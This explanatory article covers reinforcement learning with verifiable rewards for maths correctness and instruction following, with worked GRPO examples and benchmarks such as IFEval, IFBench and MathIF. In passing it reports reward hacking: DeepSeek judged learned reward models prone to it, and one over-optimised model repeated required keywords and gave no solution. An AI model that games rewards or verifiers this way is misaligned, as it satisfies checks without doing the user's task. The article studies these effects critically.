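# Rewarding correct reasoning and instruction following together in reinforcement learning

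## The two rewards and how training uses them

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by using a rule or a program to score each answer. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores answers with a second model trained to predict which ones people prefer. RLVR needs tasks with checkable outcomes. These are plentiful in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare a result with the known answer or run submitted code against tests. A program can also check many of the conditions that users attach to their requests, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a banned character. Developers can therefore use much the same setup to reward both correct answers and instruction following. But the two rewards depend on different features of the same text, so an answer can earn one without the other, even on a very easy prompt.

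### One prompt and two verifiers

Suppose a user writes:

> A printer produces 45 pages a minute. How many pages does it produce in half an hour? Use no commas in your response. Finish with the exact phrase "That is the total" and write nothing after it.

The printer question is the request, the task the user wants done. The comma ban and the closing phrase are constraints, conditions the answer must meet. Both are hard constraints, meaning code can check them. "Keep the tone friendly" would be a soft constraint, because a model or a person has to judge whether the answer meets it.

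The correctness verifier extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with the reference answer, 1350, ignoring the rest of the text. Extraction methods vary. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) uses the last number in the response for grade-school problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) requires the model to put its answer in a set format, such as inside a box. The choice can matter when the prompt includes constraints. If the user had asked for the closing phrase "Solved in 2 steps", a last-number rule would extract 2 and mark a correct solution wrong.

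The compliance verifier consists of two short functions. One searches the response for a comma, and the other tests whether the response ends with the phrase. Neither does any arithmetic, so a response consisting only of "That is the total" would earn the full compliance reward. The verifier that checks the answer would accept "1,350" if it strips the thousands separator before comparing, but the compliance verifier would count the comma as a violation.

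The model now answers four times, and each answer is several lines long. Each complete response sampled during training is called a rollout.

| Rollout | What the model wrote | Correct answer | No commas | Ends with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reaches 1350 and closes with the phrase | yes | yes | yes |
| B | Writes "1,350" in a middle line and closes with the phrase | yes | no | yes |
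| C | Reaches 1350, gives the phrase, then adds "Hope it helps." on a new line | yes | yes | no |
| D | Multiplies wrongly, gets 1250 and closes with the phrase | no | yes | yes |

Only rollout A gives a correct answer and meets every constraint. The joint success rate is the share of rollouts that do both, which here is one in four.

### From scores to an update

Lambert and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name RLVR. Their reward is a fixed amount α if the verifier accepts the response and 0 otherwise, and they set α to 10 after pilot runs. They trained the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an established algorithm that also trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict how much reward a response will receive.

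Much later work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead. DeepSeek's researchers introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to get rid of that second network. (Their own rewards still came from a learned model, so GRPO and RLVR are separate ideas that happen to fit well together.) One round of GRPO with a verifier goes like this:

1. The current model writes a group of G rollouts for the same prompt. The *DeepSeekMath* team sampled 64 per question; for *DeepSeek-R1* the company sampled 16.
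2. The verifier gives each rollout i a reward rᵢ.
3. The training program computes each rollout's advantage, Aᵢ, which measures how much better or worse than its group the rollout scored.
4. The program adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time) of rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable, and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less so. Then the next round begins.

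The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

If training rewards only correctness, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the four printer rollouts A, B, C and D get rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75. The squared distances from the mean are 0.0625 for A, B and C and 0.5625 for D. Their average is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. Rollouts A, B and C each get an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 = +0.58, and D gets −0.75 / 0.433 = −1.73.

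The update treats A, B and C alike, although B and C each break a constraint. D followed every constraint, yet the update pushes its probability down more strongly than it pushes the others up. With this kind of outcome reward, GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the comma in B's "1,350" becomes slightly more probable along with the correct arithmetic. A correctness reward contains no information about the constraints, but this does not show that correctness training must damage compliance, because the accidental pushes may well average out over many prompts.

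If a share p of the group is correct, the formula gives each correct rollout an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). Rare successes therefore get large advantages, such as +1.73 for one success among four. If all four rollouts are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Implementations such as the one in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) add a small constant to keep the standard deviation away from zero. The recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong rollout. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO usually runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO because a rollout's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. When there is only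 one reward, its size does not affect the advantages, since a reward of 10 instead of 1 for a correct answer multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by ten. Its size does matter once a second reward is added.

Clipping and a KL penalty limit each update. Clipping uses the ratio of each token's probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that wrote the rollout. A token stops contributing once this ratio has moved far enough in the rewarded direction. With a clipping value of 0.2, which Lambert and colleagues used in PPO, a token from a successful rollout stops contributing after its probability has risen by a fifth. The KL penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The penalty's weight was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*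 and 0.001 for the first model in *DeepSeek-R1*, and the *Reasoning Curriculum* recipe drops the penalty to encourage exploration.

### Making compliance countable

Constraints became usable as a training signal only after people had written programs to check them. According to *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), evaluations of instruction following had largely relied on human preference or a language model acting as judge, which were expensive and hard to reproduce. In November 2023, *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test set restricted to constraints that a short deterministic program can check. It has 25 constraint types in nine groups, including keywords, length, language, letter case and punctuation. The comma ban and the closing phrase in the printer prompt are both among the 25 types.

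Zhou and colleagues built the 541 prompts by appending one to three random constraints to each base prompt. Random constraints can contradict each other (for example, five paragraphs in under 20 words), so the team used a language model to find and remove illogical combinations. They then had a model rephrase the remaining prompts, and checked and edited every prompt by hand.

They also defined the measures that most later work reports. Per-constraint accuracy, which they call instruction-level accuracy, is the share of all constraints that the responses meet. Per-prompt accuracy is the share of prompts on which the response meets every constraint. Each measure has a strict and a loose version. Strict scoring tests the response as the model wrote it. Loose scoring tests eight versions: the original, the text without markdown asterisks, without its first line, or without its last line, and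 the combinations of these edits. A constraint counts as met if any version passes.

Under strict scoring, the printer rollouts meet six of eight constraints, or 75%, and fully meet two of four prompts, or 50%. Loose scoring passes rollout C because the phrase comes last once "Hope it helps." is removed, which raises the figures to 87.5% and 75%. Loose scoring is meant to correct such false negatives, but it also creates false positives. Zhou and colleagues warn that a response over a word limit can pass when the program deletes its first line. In the printer example, an opening line of "Sure, here it is:" breaks the comma ban but passes because the program deletes it.

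These choices change scores by several points. GPT-4's responses from November 2023 scored 76.9% on strict per-prompt accuracy and 85.4% on loose per-constraint accuracy. PaLM 2 S, a weaker Google model, scored 43.1% and 59.1% on the same two measures. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) describes the average of all four measures as the standard protocol, and Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a UK government implementation of the test, uses that average as its final score. DeepSeek, however, reports strict per-prompt accuracy. Lambert and colleagues label the same score of 82.4 as loose per-prompt accuracy in one table and as strict in another. Anyone comparing IFEval scores across papers has to find out which measure each score uses, which is sometimes impossible.

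### Training on both kinds of check

In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues used IFEval's automatic grading checks to assign rewards in training. Their RLVR data for Tülu 3, a family of openly released models, contained 7,473 grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset, 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, and 14,973 prompts with constraints, so exactly half the data was mathematics and half was instruction following. They built the constraint prompts by taking instructions from an existing tuning dataset and adding constraints of IFEval's types.

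The gains were fairly small. The model with 8 billion parameters rose from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K, from 42.0 to 43.7 on MATH and from 81.1 to 82.4 on IFEval. At 70 billion parameters, GSM8K stayed at 93.5, while MATH and IFEval each gained less than a point. A single run evidently improved both reasoning and instruction following in the smaller model, although training used the same constraint types that IFEval tests.

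*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes training a first model, R1-Zero, on the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. The format reward resembles a compliance reward, but it checked only whether a response enclosed its reasoning in a designated pair of tags. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking, where training raises the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to represent.

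The tags came from DeepSeek's own template and were the same for every prompt. A model can earn a reward for using them by learning one fixed habit, whereas following users' instructions requires reading conditions that change from prompt to prompt. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, yet it met all the constraints on only 46.6% of IFEval prompts by the strict measure. The final R1 reached 83.3% after DeepSeek added conversational examples, further tuning and a training stage that included general requests. R1-Zero started from a base model with no instruction tuning, and DeepSeek gives no IFEval score for that base model, so the 46.6% doesn't isolate the effect of the format reward. It does show that a model can't be assumed to follow users' instructions just because its training included a format reward.

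By 2025 IFEval was becoming less useful for comparing models, with some as small as 2 billion parameters scoring above 80%. In response, *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new constraint types in seven categories: count, ratio, words, sentence, format, custom and copy. One constraint requires two declarative sentences for every question, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. The requests come from an unreleased portion of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and human annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. In a second, multi-turn setting, the model has to rewrite an earlier answer to fit a new constraint. Answers are scored both strictly and loosely, as in IFEval.

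The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 82.4 on IFEval but only 28.9 on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute such gaps to overfitting on a small set of familiar constraints. Overfitting probably explains much of the drop, but they also chose the IFBench constraints for difficulty, so the drop reflects harder constraints as well as unfamiliar ones.

### Same prompt or separate prompts

The Tülu 3 recipe and the printer prompt combine the two rewards in different ways. Tülu 3 combines them across prompts. Each prompt has one verifier, so maths answers aren't checked for commas, and answers to constraint prompts aren't checked for truth or usefulness. The two objectives train the same model, so any competition between them happens through its weights. Under GRPO, the program would normalise the maths rewards and the compliance rewards separately, because a group holds rollouts for only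 one prompt.

The printer prompt combines both rewards on a single prompt, so one response has to pass both verifiers. Whoever designs the training must then decide how much reward rollouts B and D should get relative to A, and whether to merge the two scores before or after computing advantages. *DeepSeek-R1* contains a modest example of this combination. To stop the model from mixing languages, DeepSeek measured the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language and added that share directly to the reward, on both maths and other prompts. DeepSeek, rather than the user, again set the condition.

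A prompt can also contain both tasks while training rewards only one. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a maths problem about a flower shop's profits comes with four constraints, including a minimum of 972 words and a set of required keywords. A model over-optimised on constraints alone repeated the required keywords in bold and gave no solution.

The two arrangements also call for different measurements. For training across prompts, a maths score and a compliance score on separate test sets measure what the developer set out to improve. A user with the printer prompt needs a response that is both correct and fully compliant, and separate scores don't show how often that happens. Among the four rollouts, 75% are correct and 50% comply fully, so the joint success rate could be anywhere from 25% (the actual figure) to 50%. Even that range depends on measuring both rates on the same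 prompts. If a model scores 90% on a maths test and 80% on IFEval, those scores tested maths and constraints separately, so its joint success rate on prompts that contain both could be well below either number.

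## Measuring what each objective costs the other

If a model answers 60% of a test's problems correctly and meets every constraint on 50% of them, its joint success rate could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. With 100 prompts, the 60 correct responses and the 50 compliant ones add up to 110, so at least 10 responses must be both. No more than 50 can be both, because only 50 comply. If correctness and compliance were unrelated, about 30 responses would be expected to be both.

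| Overlap | Correct and compliant | Correct only | Compliant only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible | 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Unrelated | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Largest possible | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 |

If c is the share of responses that are correct and f is the share that are fully compliant, the share that are both lies between max(0, c + f − 1) and min(c, f). It equals c × f when correctness and compliance are independent. All three rows of the table have the same c and f, but a user who needs both would get five times as many usable responses in the last row as in the first.

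An audit requires two versions of each problem, one bare and one with constraints attached, and a score for both correctness and compliance on the same response. Comparing correctness on the two versions shows how much the constraints reduce it. Comparing compliance on the constrained version before and after training on correctness alone shows how much that training reduces compliance. Comparing correctness before and after training on compliance alone shows the reverse effect. The sampling settings, token limit and answer-extraction method must stay the same throughout, or changes in them will also affect the results.

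Averages can also mislead when a prompt has many checks of one kind. In *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write a program that labels multiples of 3 "Fizz", multiples of 11 "Buzz" and multiples of both "FizzBuzz", with one test for each input from 1 to 60. Partway through a run that rewarded the share of tests passed, the programs passed 98.07% of tests on average. But they had only a 0.03% chance of correctly handling 33, the only number in the range divisible by both 3 and 11, so almost none of the programs were correct.

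### MathIF

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) introduced MathIF in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*. This test set attaches constraints to maths problems and scores models on both the maths and the constraints. Its 420 prompts use 90 problems each from GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva and an olympiad collection, plus all 60 from the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers. They range in difficulty from primary-school word problems to what the team calls world-level competition.

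The constraints come from 15 types that a Python program can check, in four groups: length, wording (including the language of the response), format, and fixed openings or endings. Both constraints in the printer prompt are among these types. Fu and colleagues combined the types into 30 pairs and 15 triples after removing incompatible combinations. A third of the prompts have one constraint, a third have two, and a third have three.

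Their "hard accuracy" is the same measure as IFEval's per-prompt accuracy, and their "soft accuracy" is the average share of constraints met per prompt. A response counts as correct if its final answer exactly matches the reference, even if it violates constraints. They tested 23 openly available reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on 213 of 420 prompts (50.71%).

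| Model | Full compliance | Correct without constraints | Correct with constraints | Possible joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.71% | 71.43% | 64.29% | 15.00–50.71% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.81% | 72.62% | 70.00% | 13.81–43.81% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.43% | 71.19% | 54.05% | 0–41.43% |
| QwQ-32B | 40.24% | 70.95% | 68.81% | 9.05–40.24% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.14% | 52.86% | 31.67% | 0–17.14% |
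| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.47% | 65.48% | 67.62% | 0–15.47% |

The last column follows from the formula above, and its wide range shows how little we can determine from the two averages. Adding constraints lowered correctness in 21 of the 23 models, by between 0.96 points (four prompts) and 23.33 points. The R1-Distill models, which learned by supervised fine-tuning on responses from DeepSeek-R1, lost between 14 and 23 points. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, whose training included reinforcement learning, lost less than three. The size of the loss evidently depends heavily on how a model was made.

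Compliance also fell on harder problems. Qwen3-14B met every constraint on 71.11% of GSM8K prompts but only 20.00% of AIME prompts. The effect of adding constraints is less clear. Qwen3-14B fully complied on 63.57% of prompts with one constraint, 40.71% with two and 47.86% with three. The test includes only 15 combinations of three constraints, so the rise from two to three may mean that those combinations contain easier constraints.

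All 23 models date from May 2025 or earlier, and there don't appear to be published MathIF scores for the frontier models of 2026. Researchers still use the test on smaller models but don't always score it the same way. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026), for instance, leaves out the GSM8K prompts, which are the easiest, and reports loose per-constraint accuracy separately for the reasoning and the final answer. Its compliance figures therefore can't be compared with the 50.71%.

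### What correctness training did to compliance

Fu and colleagues also trained four Qwen2.5 models themselves, two general and two specialised in mathematics, using GRPO with a correctness reward on about 40,000 maths problems. The maths score below is an average over five benchmarks without added constraints.

| Starting model | Full compliance, before → after | Change in prompts | Maths score, before → after |
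|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00% → 9.52% | −2 | 1.21 → 14.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95% → 10.48% | −23 | 13.59 → 28.39 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28% → 8.33% | −4 | 18.91 → 24.88 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76% → 7.85% | −8 | 20.68 → 32.61 |

Compliance fell in all four runs, but the losses of two and four prompts are well within the noise. With 420 prompts and a compliance rate near 10%, the standard error of a single score is about 1.5 points, or six prompts. The team also sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which makes a model's responses vary between attempts. The drop of 23 prompts for Qwen2.5-7B is more than twice the standard error of the difference and is probably real, though it comes from one training run.

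Supervised fine-tuning reduced the same model's compliance more. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 18,000 worked solutions from QwQ-32B cut compliance to 7.86%. After subsequent GRPO training, compliance was 7.62% and the maths score was 32.82.

In a second set of runs, Fu and colleagues continued reinforcement learning from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with rollouts capped at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. A rollout that hit the cap was cut off and received no reward, so a low cap favoured short reasoning.

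| Rollout cap | Full compliance | Maths score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.14% | 36.13 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.05% | 28.73 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.43% | 36.32 |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.91% | 40.03 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.29% | 39.82 |

Between the shortest and the longest cap, compliance fell by 20 prompts and the maths score rose by 11 points. Fu and colleagues report that compliance declines consistently as the cap rises, which is true of soft accuracy but not quite of full compliance. Compliance and maths performance also don't seem to trade off at a fixed rate. The 4,000-token run raised the maths score by almost four points over the starting model and lowered compliance by one prompt.

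### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Fu and colleagues conclude from these results that reasoning and instruction following inherently trade off, but their own comparison of 23 models does not show this. The correlation between correctness on the bare problems and full compliance works out to about +0.77, so the better reasoners usually complied more. Model size and general training quality probably explain much of this correlation, since both improve almost everything, but a simple trade-off would have made it negative.

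They also sorted the responses of four models by whether they were correct and whether they complied. Fewer responses did both than did only one, which they interpret as a sign that models often sacrifice one objective for the other. Low scores can produce this pattern without any sacrifice. Qwen3-0.6B was correct on 32.14% of the constrained prompts and compliant on 27.86%. If the two were unrelated, 9% of its responses would do both, 23% would be only correct and 19% only compliant. A better test is to compare the share of responses that did both with the product of the correctness and compliance rates, preferably within one level of difficulty, because hard problems lower both scores and can hide a real conflict.

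The evidence from training has a larger gap, because no run rewarded compliance with users' constraints. The only addition to the correctness reward, in some runs, was 0.1 for including the tags that mark off the reasoning. This bonus brought Qwen2.5-7B's compliance back up to 14.52%, with a lower maths score of 24.80, but made little difference to the two maths-specialised models. Correctness-only training can evidently reduce compliance, but these runs don't test whether a model can improve on both when training rewards both. The smaller Tülu 3 model did improve on both, and later sections cover methods designed to achieve this.

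The starting points matter too, because a model that meets every constraint on 10% of prompts has hardly learned to follow them. Some of its passes may be accidental, since an ordinary maths solution can fall under a word limit or avoid a forbidden keyword. Several of the trained models ended up between 7.6% and 8.6%, which could be roughly the rate of accidental passes. Damage to a well-developed ability might look quite different. In Fu and colleagues' one comparison with stronger models, three reasoning models scored 11 to 23 points lower on IFEval than the instruction-tuned models they came from. But at least two of the three learned to reason by supervised fine-tuning alone, so their losses can't be attributed to reinforcement learning.

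Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) measured the costs in both directions in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*. They trained one copy of each of two base models on maths with a final-answer verifier, and another on constraints with a verifier that required all of them to pass. They then sampled 32 responses per test prompt. Maths training raised average IFEval compliance by 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose MathIF compliance had dropped by eight prompts in the earlier runs. It also raised Qwen3-8B-Base's compliance by 6.5 points on IFEval and 3.2 on IFBench.

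By contrast, the share of IFEval prompts on which at least one of the 32 responses complied fell by 11.4 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 9.8 points for Qwen3-8B-Base. Where the models had sometimes complied, they increasingly complied either always or never. A user who sees one response is still better off on average, but training the models for compliance afterwards may be harder, because GRPO provides no learning signal when every rollout in a group gets the same reward.

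Compliance-only training more clearly harmed maths. The chance of finding a correct AIME answer fell at every number of samples Wei and colleagues tried, from 4 to 32. The models had begun to state an answer first instead of working towards it, and when the team controlled how responses opened, the opening affected the chance of reaching a correct answer. On MathIF, improvements in maths or compliance carried over only partly to responses that were both correct and compliant. Each configuration was trained only once, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, but the opposite results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B show that whether compliance rises or falls depends on the training data and the test.

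### Errors of reasoning and errors of extraction

A constraint can also lower the correctness score without affecting the reasoning. If a response had to end with "Solved in 2 steps", for example, a grader that uses the last number as the answer would take 2. *TMS* (2026) uses this last-number rule only when the response has no LaTeX "\boxed{}" command. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) uses a stricter rule that reads only the final statement of the form "Answer: N" and does not fall back on an earlier one if the last is malformed. The stricter rule is less likely to pick up a stray number, but it will reject a correct solution that departs from the expected form.

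Several of MathIF's constraints can lead to answers in a form the scorer doesn't expect. One requires all capital letters, but the command "\boxed" contains lower-case letters. A response that uses it breaks the constraint if the compliance verifier checks the raw text, and if the response uses "\BOXED" instead, the extractor may miss the answer. A ban on commas causes trouble whenever the answer is a pair of coordinates. Fu and colleagues checked their prompts by hand for constraints that contradicted the problem, which should have caught the worst conflicts, but their exact-match scoring does not distinguish a wrong answer from a right one in an unexpected form.

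Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined maths problems that models failed only after constraints were added. They had a language model judge whether each failed response was still right in substance. Models that answer directly mostly made reasoning errors, while models that write out long reasoning often had a correct solution that failed on form, for example because it lacked a unit. MathIF mostly tests models that write out long reasoning, so some of the drop in correctness it measures may well come from correct solutions that failed on form.

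Some of these failures are the model's fault. In one programming example, the task specified a function called "are_intervals_intersecting", and a constraint asked for function or variable names to include the word "close". Gemini 2.5 Flash put the word into the function's name, though it could have satisfied the constraint by naming a variable instead. The function's logic was right, but any program calling it by the specified name would break, so a judge that marks this response correct is too generous.

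Extraction can also exaggerate the gains from training. According to *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), short runs mostly teach a model the expected format, and reasoning improves more slowly. After an early plateau, 2,000 further steps raised accuracy under lenient extraction from 30.0% to 40.8%, and strict accuracy reached the same 40.8% as the model learned to use the required tags almost every time. Under strict scoring alone, the gain from better formatting would also have looked like better maths. Better formatting could likewise explain part of the rise from 1.21 to 14.58 in Fu and colleagues' smallest model. The simplest safeguard is to score every response with a strict and a lenient extractor, on both bare and constrained prompts, and to read a sample of the responses where the two scores differ.

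### Constraints a model has already met

MathIF's constraints may be hard in themselves. Solving an AIME problem without a single comma takes some effort, which could itself reduce correctness. Qi and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by collecting problems that a model solved without constraints, then deriving constraints from its successful responses. If a solution had 20 sentences and avoided the word "metal", the new prompt might ask for at least 18 sentences and forbid "metal". The model had already written a correct response that met these constraints, so it should be able to do so again.

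Their measure, SustainScore, is the share of previously solved problems that a model still solves when the prompt includes five such constraints. They tested 21 models on mathematics, questions that require combining several facts, and programming. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025 and the newest model in the set, had SustainScores of 96.7% in maths, 85.0% on the questions and 92.6% in programming. GPT-4.1 mini had 94.3% in maths but only 50.8% in programming, despite scoring 90.9% on IFEval. A model that does well on compliance and on the task separately may therefore still fail to combine them.

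The maths losses are smaller than they look, though. As a control, Qi and colleagues padded the original problems with extra words to match the length of the constrained versions, without adding any conditions. They call the resulting drop negligible, but it averaged 5.4 points across the six models in this test, about half the 10.6-point drop with constraints. A drop from rewording alone is expected because the measure includes only problems a model solved on its first attempt, and some of those successes were lucky. That leaves around five points of interference from the constraints.

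When developers use SustainScore to compare training methods, it can also favour models that ignore constraints, because adding constraints does little to hurt their performance. Qi and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning on maths kept more of their solutions than instruction-tuned models or models fine-tuned on long reasoning. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B kept 95.8%, compared with 92.8% for the instruction-tuned model from the same family, but it scored only 52.8% on IFEval, against the other model's 87.4%. On MathIF, it complied fully on 15.47% of prompts, and its correctness went up when constraints were added.

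AceReason-Nemotron-14B and a Llama model trained with GRPO did better. They kept 92.1% and 88.0% of their maths solutions, respectively, slightly more than their instruction-tuned counterparts. Their IFEval scores were within about three points of those counterparts' scores, so in these two models at least, robustness did not come from ignoring the user's instructions.

### Distance and attention

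Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning harms compliance because it separates the constraint from the final answer. The constraint comes before the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working, which can run to thousands of tokens. In three models, responses with longer traces complied less often. This comparison is weak evidence on its own, since hard problems call for more reasoning and also have lower compliance. A second test held the problems fixed. Whenever a 1.5-billion-parameter model tried to stop reasoning about a GSM8K problem, the team inserted the word "Wait" to make it continue. The model's soft accuracy fell steadily as insertions rose from two to eight.

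Adding "Wait" and a repetition of the constraint at the end of the reasoning trace, just before the model wrote its answer, improved compliance but reduced correctness. Qwen3-32B's full compliance rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, while its correctness fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's compliance rose from 17.14% to 21.66%, and its correctness fell from 31.67% to 22.38%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B had the worst tradeoff, losing 22 points of correctness and gaining less than one point of soft accuracy.

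Repeating the constraint may have improved Qwen3-32B's results overall, although Fu and colleagues take this as confirmation of the trade-off. The model complied on 65 more prompts and got 26 fewer right. If correctness and compliance were independent, the expected number of responses that were both correct and compliant would rise from about 129 to 159. For the smaller DeepSeek model, the same calculation gives a slight fall, from 23 to 20. The measured joint rates would show whether these changes occurred. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of distance, because a repeated constraint is more prominent as well as closer.

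*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, found little relation between the length of a model's reasoning and its effect on compliance. Models answered the IFEval prompts both directly and after reasoning step by step. Reasoning lowered compliance in 13 of 14 models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet only from 90.6% to 90.2%. Reasoning also lowered every model's score on ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions with constraints that depend on each other. Across prompts, correlations between the length of the reasoning and the change in compliance ranged from −0.18 to +0.15, with no consistent sign. IFEval prompts need far less reasoning than an AIME problem, so length might still matter in very long traces.

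In many cases, reasoning made models more likely to follow instructions such as producing valid JSON, wrapping a response in quotation marks or using a rare letter the required number of times. One prompt asked for a cover letter that ended with a phone number and nothing after it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed when it answered directly, because it put a full stop after the number. With reasoning, it noted that nothing could follow the number and left the full stop out.

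Reasoning did harm when models concentrated on content and forgot simple conditions such as a word limit, or when they added helpful extras that broke a rule. The two examples that Li and colleagues print in full are less convincing than this description. In one, Claude wrote an Italian haiku without commas, as requested, and failed because its reasoning contained commas. In the other, the prompt banned commas and asked the model to repeat the entire request, which itself contained a comma. The direct response left out the sentence with the comma and passed both checks; the response with reasoning repeated that sentence and failed. If such cases are common, some of the measured harm comes from the scoring. (Users can also place constraints on the reasoning itself, and the best model tested in *ReasonIF* (2025) met these less than 25% of the time.)

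To explain the losses, Li and colleagues measured attention, which is how a language model weights earlier tokens when it produces the next one. They located the words of each constraint in the prompt and averaged the attention those words received while the model wrote its answer. In most cases the average was lower after reasoning than without it, and the drop was larger where reasoning had reduced compliance. The published measurements come from models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

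Qi and colleagues found what looks like the reverse. On constrained maths problems, models attended more to the constraints in wrong responses than in right ones, and the gap widened towards the end. At each step, the researchers took the tokens that carried half of the attention and divided the constraints' share of those tokens by their share of the whole text. They averaged this ratio over the last four layers in each of seven models.

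The two findings are compatible because Li and colleagues were explaining broken constraints, while Qi and colleagues were explaining wrong answers. A model could break a constraint by attending to it too little and get a problem wrong by attending to the constraint too much. Consistent with this, repeating the constraint in MathIF raised compliance and lowered correctness.

Neither team altered attention to see whether the outcome changed, so the cause could run the other way. A model may attend to a constraint more often when it has trouble satisfying it. Length alone can also move the two measures in opposite directions. Attention weights always sum to one, so a long trace tends to lower the average that Li and colleagues report. Qi and colleagues divide by the constraints' share of the text, which shrinks as a response grows, so their score can rise. A much better test of whether the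 two objectives compete for attention would be to strengthen or weaken attention to the constraint on a fixed set of prompts and count the responses that are both correct and compliant.

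## Building the compliance reward

To improve compliance as well, a training run needs a second reward. Short functions can score the hard constraints. For the soft ones, developers usually have another language model, called the judge, read the prompt and response and decide whether they were met. Judges are slow and often miscount, but they can assess tone, which code can't.

### Code, a judge, or both

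*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared verifiers before training by testing how often each could pick which of two responses followed a prompt better. The test is called IFBench but is unrelated to the test set of that name introduced earlier. When the worse response broke only hard constraints, code picked correctly in 60.6% of cases and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, in 31.5%. When it broke only soft constraints, code was correct in 13.2% of cases and QwQ-32B in 48.1%. Some of these scores are below the 50% expected from random guessing, probably because ties count as failures. Using code for hard constraints and QwQ-32B for soft ones gave the best overall result, 58.1%.

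In the VerIF training reward, code returns 1 if the response meets every hard constraint (length, format and keywords) and 0 otherwise. QwQ-32B scores all the soft constraints together in the same way, using one pass to save time. The reward is the average of the two scores, so it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

To build the training data, the team sampled 25,000 existing instructions with their responses and had a model describe constraints that each response already met, such as its style. A script derived length limits from the response's actual length. Another model wrote the code for the hard constraints, and the team found almost no errors when they checked it by hand. They dropped prompts with fewer than two constraints, which left about 22,000, with an average of 6.2 constraints each. Roughly 78% of the constraints are soft.

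They then trained two models with GRPO. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 59.9% to 75.6% on strict per-prompt IFEval. The supervised fine-tuned checkpoint of Tülu 3 rose from 68.4% to 84.5%, compared with 79.7% for the finished Tülu 3. The table shows this second model's results with other verifiers. Multi-IF tests multi-turn conversations in several languages, and CFBench covers a wide range of constraint types.

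| Source of the reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft (VerIF) | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| QwQ-32B for both | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| QwQ-32B for soft, no reward for hard | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard, no reward for soft | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Code for hard, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for soft | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

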